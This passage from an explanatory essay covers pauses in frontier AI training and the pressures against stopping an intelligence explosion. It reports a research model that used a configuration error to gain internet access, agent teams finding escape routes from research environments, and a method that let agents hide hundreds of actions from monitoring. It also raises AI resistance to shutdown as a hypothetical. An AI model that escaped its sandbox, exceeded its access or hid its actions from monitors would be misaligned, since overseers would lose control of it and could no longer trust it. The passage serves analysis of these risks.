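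The second pause, which covered OpenAI's most capable models, came in September after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. It lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them reach the live internet, and OpenAI repaired the flaws before resuming training on 1 October.

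Chalmers thought that a decision not to continue was the most likely thing to prevent an explosion, and these pauses show that a company can still make that decision. Pausing can also help, since the tests exposed ways to escape that an agent might otherwise have found first. But OpenAI decided for itself when it was safe to resume. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and another safety group, Redwood Research, had found a way for agents to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it has fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but that neither group has verified this.

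Other companies didn't have to stop when OpenAI paused. METR's report lists two unreleased Anthropic models that finished training around the same time, one in August–September and the other in September–October. There is no evidence that Anthropic hurried to take advantage, and its chief executive was publicly asking the whole industry to slow down. But at 1.9 times its earlier pace, Anthropic would make as much progress in the 11 days that OpenAI was paused as it used to make in three weeks.

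The faster the loop runs, the more progress a company loses by pausing. If AI progress were ten times as fast as it used to be, a company that paused for the same 11 days would miss nearly four months of progress at the old pace, enough to erase a three-month lead measured at that pace. An intelligence explosion would therefore make the loss from pausing largest when people had the most reason to pause. A rule that bound every company would prevent much of this loss.

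Pressure can also come from outside the industry. Cunningham and colleagues note that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. A town council can refuse permission for a data centre even though it can't judge whether a training run is safe, and less computing power would slow the loop if chips are the bottleneck.

The evidence as of 2026 suggests that a rival continuing its research is a bigger obstacle to stopping the loop than an AI system resisting shutdown. That could change if AI systems begin to lead most of the research, or if their supervisors can no longer tell what the systems are doing.
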